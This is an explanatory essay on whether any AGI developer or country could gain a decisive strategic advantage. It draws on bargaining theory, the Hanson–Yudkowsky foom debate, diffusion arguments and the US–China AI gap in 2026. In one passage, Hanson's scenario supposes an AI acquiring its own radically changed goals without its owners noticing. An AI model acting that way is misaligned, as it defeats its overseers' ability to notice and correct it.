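# Skeptics who doubt that any AGI leader will gain a decisive advantage

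## When a promise of restraint matters, and what the skeptics deny

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, at their level or above. Definitions vary slightly, and most of those in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also include some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI well beyond AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

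If one country developed AGI first and could use it to dominate the others, it might promise not to, but the others would have little reason to believe it. Some economists, computer scientists and political scientists think this worry is overstated. In their view, no leader will get far enough ahead for anyone to need such a promise.

A dominating lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition: "a level of technological and other advantages" large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". That is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get its way in all three. The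 advantage needed also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, notes that a technology able to win the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may take much more than the power to destroy. A country that can ruin its rivals but is still exposed to their missiles does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

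### Why a promise can fail

The standard account of the problem with promises comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach a deal and fight instead, when war harms both sides and there should be some deal that both would have preferred. Part of his answer is that states bluff about their strength and resolve. The other part is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later be strong enough to break its promise. No court or police force can hold the stronger state to its word.

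Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which one state is rising, the other is declining, and both can see it. The rising state would gladly promise moderation today in exchange for being left alone, but it will ask for more once it has the leverage. The declining state attacks, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other has grown. In the model, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the costs of war, so the distrust comes entirely from their situation and doesn't require a low opinion of the rival's character.

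Fearon gives the example of 1914, when German leaders saw Russian power growing and feared what a stronger Russia would do to their ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have pursued one. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

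### An example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, an AI leader and a rival spend ten years dividing 100 units a year of whatever they compete over. The rival can fight now, while the two are still closely matched, and expect 35 a year, or 350 in all, after allowing for the damage and the chance of losing. The leader would get 45 a year from the same fight. Fighting wastes the other 20, so both would do better with a steady split of 60 for the leader and 40 for the rival.

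Suppose that by next year the leader's AI will let it take 95 of the 100 whenever it likes, leaving the rival 5. The leader's promise of 40 a year is then worthless. The leader can guarantee only this year's 100, and even if it gives the rival all of that, the rival ends up with 100 plus nine years at 5, which is 145. The rival gets 350 by acting now, so the leader can't offer enough to stop it.

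Now suppose the lead changes little, and the rival could still secure 35 a year by fighting later. The leader will have to leave it at least that much. An offer of 40 this year then gives the rival 40 plus nine years at 35, or 355, so it accepts without needing a promise.

Between these cases lies a range:

| What the leader would later leave the rival, per year | The most the rival can get by waiting | Better than acting now (350)? |
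|---|---|---|
| 5 | 145 | No |
| 20 | 280 | No |
| 28 | 352 | Just |
| 35 | 415 | Yes |

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could get by fighting. Here it is 200 (1,000, less 450 for the leader and 350 for the rival). If the leader can take 95 a year starting next year, what it can secure rises from 450 to 855. That shift of 405 is about twice the surplus, so bargaining breaks down.

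The skeptics do not need to show that AGI changes nothing, since the leader can compensate a rival for a fall from 35 to 28 with a large payment up front. But showing that nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage does not quite show that the commitment problem has gone away, because the bargain can fail even when the leader's advantage falls well short of world domination. A rival that expects to keep 20 a year has not been conquered, yet it still does better to act now.

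The skeptics accept this logic but deny that the shift would be so large. Fearon himself is the best example. Thirty years after his article on war, he contributed a paper to Kreps and colleagues in which he doubts that AGI could overcome a well-armed nuclear state.

### Being right and being believed

So far the rival has known which future it faces. In practice it has to guess. Let it give probability *p* to the bad future, where it gets 5 a year, and the remaining probability to the one where it gets 35. The leader's best offer, all 100 this year, is then worth

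100 + 45*p* + 315(1 − *p*) = 415 − 270*p*.

This falls below 350 once *p* exceeds about 24%, so a rival that puts the chance of the bad future at only 25% still has reason to act.

The 24% comes from invented figures and is not an estimate of any real threshold. If a fight were so ruinous that it secured the rival only 20 a year, whether fought now or later, the threshold would rise to about 59%. Two nuclear powers are closer to this position, which is one reason even serious fear may not lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion, with AI improving AI ever faster, would make such a gamble more likely.

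Wherever the threshold lies, the skeptics' view can reduce the risk of conflict only if leaders believe it. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in a September 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues. The path to conflict that he links most closely to the AGI race is a preventive attack, meant to halt a rival's "real or imagined progress". He argues that whether one happens depends less on how fast AGI is coming or what it will do than on what leaders believe about those things, so a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to win could still attack. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but doubts that the US government could manage this, because companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to promote AGI and a louder voice than the government. Mueller does not predict war, and he sees no clear reason why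 deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than in other disputes, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

The rival's guess is also hard to correct, because so much of AI is hidden. Satellites can find a data center and help estimate its capacity, but they reveal little about the algorithms running inside, as the online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes. This matters because, according to the summary of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's work in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a military build-up can lead to preventive war only if rivals are uncertain about it. They would deter in advance any build-up they could fully observe.

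The probability *p* depends on whether the leader could dominate and whether it would then exploit its position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of dominance above 50% for a country that alone develops superintelligence, and adds that nobody could punish such a country for breaking earlier treaties. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses whether the leader would exploit its position. It suggests that making adversaries more confident that the leader would not trample them might be enough to keep them from going to war, and that this confidence would have to last only until the strategic situation changed. The skeptics doubt that the leader could dominate at all. If they are right and the rival agrees, the leader's intentions matter much less.

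### Three tests for a would-be hegemon

The skeptics deny different things. The economist Robin Hanson expects any one developer's lead to be small. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to turn into economic and military power slowly, whoever leads. Fearon's 2025 paper grants that the lead could be substantial and could turn into power fairly quickly, but argues that the leader still could not overcome rivals with nuclear weapons.

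Each claim corresponds to one of three conditions a leader must meet to dominate. It must get far ahead, convert its lead into usable power before others catch up, and have enough of that power to prevail against states that can hit back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrived at a similar list by asking what advocates of a race to superintelligence have to assume. They concluded that AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrents and bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, since other states could keep rough parity if the gains were gradual.

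The leader must pass all three tests, which helps the skeptics' case, though less than one might expect. Suppose the rival gives the leader a 60% chance of passing each test, given that it has passed the earlier ones, and assumes that a dominant leader would exploit its position. Then *p* is about 22%, just under the threshold in the example. At 65% per test, *p* is about 27%, and the bargain fails. Mild doubt about every test therefore leaves *p* close to the threshold, so to reassure the rival, the skeptics need at least one test that looks very hard.

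Slowness needs separate treatment, because it works differently from the other two. Suppose that what the rival could secure by fighting fell by only 3 a year, from 35 to 32 and so on. If it waited a year and then fought, it would get 288 instead of 350. The leader could make up the difference with 62 this year, a little less the next, and keep the peace step by step. But stretch the ten years to thirty and the first payment comes to 122, which is more than there is to give. Fearon's own model has the same feature. There the declining state attacks when

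δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one. As δ approaches 1 the right-hand side shrinks to nothing, and a small rise in the other side's strength is enough. Colin Krainin (2015) likewise found that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. So a slow conversion of AI into power buys time for rivals to respond, but a rival that expects the slide to continue for decades may take little comfort from the pace.

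Those who expect one winner think a leader could pass every test. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. It quotes in support the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". On this view, AI that does AI research will widen even a small lead until nobody can close it, and the leader will then build weapons that defeat any defense.

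## How far ahead can one developer or country get? Robin Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single AI project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He doubts there will be a local takeoff, or "foom", in which ability rises very fast inside one project while everyone else stays roughly where they were. His main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who shared a blog with him when the debate began. Their exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

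Hanson accepts that growth may become very fast, but he expects large parts of the world to speed up together. In *AI Risk Again*, a restatement he wrote after ChatGPT appeared, he says that if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition lasting about a decade at some point in the next few centuries. It will then double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, and that a second transition, to even faster growth, could plausibly follow within a year or two.

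### Why Hanson expects small leads

In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company would build tools that helped it build better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and continue until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

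The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in much this way. His team developed the mouse, a working hypertext system and networked computing, and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart had seen in detail what was coming long before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

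The rest of Hanson's case depends on the premise that innovation consists mostly of small advances. He gave some evidence for it in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. The most heavily cited papers in any academic field account for only a small part of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the biggest jumps made up a small share of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was an unusually large step, but he thought computing had produced steps like it for 70 years.

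Hanson also thinks there is no single place to improve intelligence, because the word means being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate parts. When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, Hanson compared its readers to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and expects some blacksmith to forge one and use it to rule the town.

A team that improves its software usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next project and lets others build on the result. A secretive team gives up that income and would have to out-innovate the whole world, including all the other AI projects, without having the world as a customer. Hanson grants that better software helps people write better software, but this feedback gives a project little advantage if it works nearly as well outside the project as inside.

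In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson adds that even in the industrial revolution and the computer age, fast progress has rarely been "lumpy", and that the best AIs in each area have many rivals of similar ability. He says a local takeoff needs an advance that is very large, improves abilities across the board and stays secret inside one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, and all three together should be much rarer. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. But they are probably not independent, because a method that improves an AI at nearly everything, including AI research, is the kind that would produce a very large jump. If the chance of a very large jump given such a method were 50% instead of 10%, the chance of all three would rise to one in 200.

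Hanson puts the probability of the scenario at "much less than one percent". The scenario requires a large lead, but it also requires the AI to become an agent with its own goals, those goals to change radically, and its owners not to notice. A government that wants to dominate its rivals needs only a large lead and an AI that obeys it. Hanson's figure does not measure the chance of an obedient AI. The chance of a large lead must be at least as high as that of the full scenario, and on his reasoning it is probably a good deal higher.

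Hanson's view also depends on circumstances. In 2008 he listed factors that widen the best competitor's lead: unequal resources, early wins that help with later ones, designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and legal barriers to sharing. Leaks, common standards and firms' need for each other's products keep the lead small. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every other. His theory therefore predicts larger leads if leaks become rare and legal barriers rise.

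### Chimpanzees and borders

Yudkowsky addressed the best evidence for Hanson's side in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should be pulling further and further ahead, but it isn't. Yudkowsky argued that this is because knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out.

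Chimpanzees did not benefit when our ancestors' brains improved, because the genetic changes responsible never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, and the gap between the species kept widening. Yudkowsky thought an AI project's internal improvements might behave like those genes. They would be changes to the project's own peculiar code, of little use to an AI with a different design, and the leading labs would not publish them. If one project then made a sudden leap, it could shut down or contain a rival only seven days behind. The leader would not sell its discovery either, because a powerful enough method would be worth more to an owner who exploited it alone than anyone could pay for it.

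He also replied that Engelbart's tools got better but the human brains using them did not, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the system that makes the improvements.

Hanson attributes humans' lead over chimpanzees and other primates mainly to shared culture. In a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he says that human and other primate brains differ only modestly, and that culture sharing may take off once a species crosses some threshold. This counts against the idea that one brilliant mind working alone could get far ahead. But it also implies that a modest difference can carry one side over a threshold and far ahead, so long as the other side can't copy what it has.

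Some critics object to Hanson's whole method. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York could kill everyone on Earth, people would work out what the bomb does rather than consult the history of economic growth. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates, only the logical possibility of several unlikely things happening together. The critic is right that a trend can't rule out an exception, but that doesn't make the exception likely, and neither man could test the mechanism itself in 2008.

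Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared methods, and this moved Yudkowsky "significantly" towards thinking that Hanson's world of many competing AIs was possible. He also suspected that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide, if someone gave one project a large enough advantage in money, computing power and researchers.

### What deep learning has borne out

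Since then, deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) has tested several of their side predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an assessment written when GPT-4 was new, gives Hanson a slightly better record overall, and a clearly better one on whether AI projects would share improvements. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the project that made them, because AI designs varied so much. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. Most of the field did settle on one type of network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech.

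Hanson's view of computing power also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability might run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. But progress since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on graphics chips, has depended on ever larger amounts of computing. That makes a sudden takeoff in a basement much less plausible. It helps Hanson's argument less for countries, because a government can withhold chips far more easily than ideas.

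Yudkowsky correctly predicted that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, would achieve little, and that AI would arrive before computer emulations of human brains. One commenter on the assessment also considers him more accurate than Hanson on timing and on how general AI designs would be. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong. Generality matters more than timing for the size of a lead. Hanson expected intelligence to consist of many specialized tools, so that an advance in one would do little for the others. Now that a single type of model does well at so many tasks, an advance that improves abilities across the board, one of his three rare ingredients, is less rare.

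Another commenter disputed the conclusion about sharing. He pointed out that developers can't simply transfer knowledge from one language model to another; at most, they can train one on the other's outputs. By 2026, American and Chinese developers were in a major dispute over this practice.

### The same lag in a faster economy

Suppose Hanson is right about everything so far, and no leader ever gets more than a few months ahead. His forecast of very fast growth then creates a difficulty for his own side. If a follower travels the same path as the leader but arrives later by a time *L*, and the economy doubles every *D*, the leader's economy is larger by a factor of

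2^(*L*/*D*).

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 15 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.41 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.05 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

At today's growth rate, a six-month lead puts the leader only about 2% ahead. If the economy doubled every three months, the same lead would make the leader four times as large as its rival, and with monthly doubling it would make the leader 64 times as large. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead would put the leader only about 17% ahead with monthly doubling. To become four times as large with that lead, the leader would have to double every three and a half days.

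Hanson's transition takes about ten years. Over that decade, a leader whose lead in time stayed constant would go from having an economy 2% larger than its rival's to one four times as large, and both sides could see this coming. Such a foreseeable shift makes promises of restraint hard to believe, and it can happen without a local takeoff. An economy four times the size of a rival's is still far from world domination, but Powell's rule implies that bargaining can break down well before that point.

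Hanson has two possible replies. First, copying may speed up along with everything else. For the gap to stay at 2% while the economy doubles every three months, the lag would have to shrink from six months to about three days. Software might spread that quickly, but chip factories and power stations probably would not, unless AI had sped up their construction just as much. Second, if the leader buys its inputs from the follower, the follower grows with it, and the formula exaggerates the gap because it treats them as separate economies. Rivals that are cutting off each other's supplies can't rely on this effect.

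### The gap in 2026

Hanson's argument concerns a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. The United States already has a large share, and he wrote in Quillette that it and its allies enjoyed "a commanding AI lead for now". The length of that lead in months is hard to measure. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in March 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and mostly come from Chinese companies, were perhaps three months behind the best closed American ones. He also counted 14 changes of leader on the benchmarks in twelve months, among four companies, and saw no sign that any of them had turned a lead into faster progress.

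This is close to what Hanson would have predicted, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that states can catch up within months. But it is one man's rough estimate, made to support his argument that nobody will monopolize AI. Benchmarks may miss differences that matter in use, and comparing public models leaves out anything a lab has built but not released.

The gap is small partly because methods spread openly. Naam notes that Chinese researchers now publish more AI papers than researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, although American papers are still the most cited. American and Chinese developers also borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

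The rest of the explanation, distillation, fits Hanson's argument less well. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that a follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's work without repeating all of it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which show developers doing this in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters noted that this could undercut American curbs on chip sales, because Chinese developers can improve their models by drawing on the abilities of American ones. It is unclear how much of the small gap is due to distillation and how much to Chinese firms' own research.

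The most disputed case is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had accessed restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the accusations are true, K3 came close to the frontier partly because Moonshot used American models and chips. Outright theft would close the gap even faster, since anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the finished model.

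A follower that depends on the leader's models and chips is vulnerable to being cut off, and in November 2026 the United States began trying to cut off Chinese companies. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses meant to restrict their use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. These data centers had let them use Nvidia processors without importing them. OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile made their models harder to distill. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two efforts as a clampdown on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

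The early effects look real but moderate. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies, who said that Z.AI had missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses overseas computing entirely. But in the same week Z.AI released a smaller model, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times that size. Followers who are short of computing have a strong reason to look for such efficiencies.

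Moonshot's delay would increase its average lag by less than the length of the delay. Suppose each of its models comes out three months behind a steadily advancing frontier. With a release every six months, the company's lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With a release every twelve months, it grows from three to fifteen and averages nine. China's overall lag would grow by less, because its other developers release at different times. In today's economy, going from six months behind to nine would widen the leader's size advantage by between one and two percentage points. If the economy doubled every three months, the same change would take the leader from four times the follower's size to eight.

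American labs could lengthen the lag further by keeping their best models to themselves, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. This would be UberTool's plan, and Hanson's old objection applies to it. A lab that doesn't sell its best models loses the revenue that pays for the next one. The objection is weaker if a government funds the next model, or if the current one is worth more doing AI research inside the lab than it would earn from customers.

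A rival deciding whether to trust the leader therefore has to estimate how long the gap would become if the leader cut off the rival's chips and access to models, rather than rely on today's gap of a few months. Evidence as of November 2026 suggests that China's gap would be some months longer, perhaps a year, though the controls on overseas computing are only weeks old.

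## How fast does a lead turn into power? "AI as Normal Technology" and diffusion

A rival that stays six or nine months behind would be fairly safe if the leader needed twenty years to turn better models into a stronger economy and army. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for such a long delay. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They also say the prediction holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so their argument could succeed even if Hanson were wrong and one developer got well ahead.

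### From a better model to a stronger country

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, such as large language models, building products on them, and using those products. Use starts when people and firms adopt a product, and it deepens as organizations change how they work. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives programming as an example. The language model came first, then the AI code editor, and then individuals used the editor to make simple apps. A new method can appear suddenly, but the later stages take time because people have to find out what works and mistakes can have serious consequences.

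The evidence for delay is strongest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used anything like a modern language model. Complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

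Learning from experience is also slow outside a computer. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only hours of practice. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but this took more than two decades. Developers could not safely test thousands of unreliable cars on public roads.

The main precedent is electricity. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of production. These changes also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

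The comparison with electric motors has a weakness, because AGI, unlike a motor, could do much of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies, such as redesigning factories, planning new procedures and writing the software to connect old systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of what an organization knows is not written down, and that societies will not allow rapid experiments on people and institutions. This answer is good for hospitals and banks but weaker for a weapons laboratory, where the government is both the user and the regulator.

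### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is how much power AI brings, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

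"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. It says that intelligence does not fit on a single scale, and that AI should be compared with people using AI rather than people alone. It expects few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where machines are so much better than people that a human partner adds almost nothing. For example, it predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be and people are already near that limit.

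These arguments mainly concern whether humans will lose control of AI. They are much less reassuring to a rival state, which has to compare people using the leader's AI with people using its own. Both countries could keep full control of their systems while one became far stronger than the other. The comparison with early humans suggests that people with the same brains can differ enormously in power if their tools differ enough. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent disasters by restricting how much power people give to capable systems, but a government determined to dominate others would give its systems that power deliberately.

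### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. They therefore give reasons for an economic lead to build slowly, but don't estimate how fast an army could exploit one. They do discuss arms races, by which they mean competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, and they think regulators can deal with these industry by industry. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They see no straightforward reason for such a race between countries, since a country that deploys AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

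In May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that other states would catch up quickly. They were disputing the idea that restricting who can build or use AI would keep dangerous systems out of the wrong hands. They see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require, and the core techniques are well known. They wrote that hostile states in particular "can match frontier capabilities within months". They do not present a new measurement, though the estimate is consistent with the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026. Advanced chips may be more of a bottleneck than they allow, since Chinese developers expect delays if they lose access.

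The two essays make a stronger case together than either does alone. Suppose AI spreads through each country's economy at an even pace over a period *T*, and the follower gets each model later by a time *L*. The leader's largest advantage is then *L*/*T* of the total gain that AI eventually brings. For a follower three months behind, this gives:

| Time for AI to spread through the economy | Leader's largest advantage, as a share of the total gain |
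|---|---|
| 20 years | About 1% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 2 years | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 50% |

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a three-month lead gives almost no advantage. The lead becomes valuable only if AI spreads within a few years, so faster adoption would weaken the skeptics' argument more than faster progress in models would.

The table assumes that both countries put AI to use at the same speed. If the leader took 20 years to put AI fully to use and the follower took 30, then after 20 years the leader would have the full gain and the follower two-thirds of it, even if both had started with the same models on the same day.

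### A winner that rivals can see coming

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks differences of this kind have determined which nations rise. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, reviews Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Its central claim is that countries have become great powers by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, rather than by dominating a few leading industries. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are useful across the whole economy and need many complementary changes. Spreading them depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones. Ding judges the United States better placed than China to build up the skills that AI requires, because American computer scientists are more widely spread through the economy.

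Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, applied the theory to armed forces, with electricity as their case. In 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia gave the first demonstration of electronic warfare by jamming the radios of Japanese battleships. But Russia had a weak electrical industry, and its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe argue that this kept the Russian military from taking full advantage of electricity. Britain put radio on its fleet in 1900, and by 1914 about half of its battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. In the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines and broke German diplomatic codes.

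Ding and Dafoe tested whether Russia's forces were simply bad at adopting anything new by comparing electricity with the submarine, which arrived at about the same time and disrupted naval warfare at least as much but had few other uses. Submarines spread quickly. By 1913, little more than a decade after the first modern one, all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. The comparison makes the theory more plausible, but it is only one case, and Russia lagged behind Britain in much besides electricity.

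Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps, because private companies develop them and sell them widely. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo does not electrify an army. Similarly, a country could download a three-month-old model and still be 20 years behind in using it. At 2.5% annual growth, an economy 20 years behind an otherwise identical one would be about 60% of its size.

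A winner could therefore still emerge, but slow diffusion suggests that it would do so gradually and visibly, since rivals can count engineers, factories and power stations. They would have decades to copy the leader, form alliances or improve their defenses. But Fearon's model implies that even a slow decline in relative power can lead to war if the declining rival expects it to continue for decades.

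Rivals may also see a technology spreading without knowing what it will do. Writers in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce destructive rays and machines that could kill whole armies, but its main early military use was communication. Even B.A. Fiske, a US naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s, rumors of a German death ray led Britain's Air Ministry to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt, who dismissed the idea and was instead working on using radio to detect aircraft. A rival watching the leader's AI spread could likewise fear a weapon that will never exist, or overlook AI's most important use.

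### Attackers, armies and war

Slow diffusion gives much less protection against cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and they have some evidence that defenders can benefit. Automated tools have long been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and although anyone could use them, they became a core part of defense. But the transition was rough, and in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. If a state can use a better model for hacking within weeks, three months is a long lead, though breaking into a rival's computers falls far short of dominating the rival.

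Ding and Dafoe show how slowly militaries, like other large organizations, can adopt new methods. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority because it let superiors on land give orders to captains at sea. Radar became important only in the Second World War, more than 50 years after the discovery it depended on.

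War can shorten such delays. The US Navy fully accepted radio only when the First World War, acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson forced it to. Britain had 154 airplanes in August 1914. Four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year, helped by cheap electricity and by civilian firms that could already mass-produce standardized goods. Britain needed only a few years to turn to war an industrial base that had taken decades to build. A country that had adopted AI widely in peacetime might likewise convert it to military use far faster than it had first adopted it. A government that feared losing a war or a race could also waive safety rules and accept accidents that no hospital would.

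### Whether AI stays normal

Derek Thompson, a journalist, accepts the economic half of the argument but not the conclusion that AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor summarize his view in their reply to Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers did not anticipate, and that this could justify extraordinary government action. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, also disagrees that AI is normal, and titled his reply *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In the scenario, progress accelerates sharply once AI can do AI research, and the history of electricity would then be a poor guide.

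Three of Alexander's co-authors and the skeptics have since set out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

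Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can learn. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

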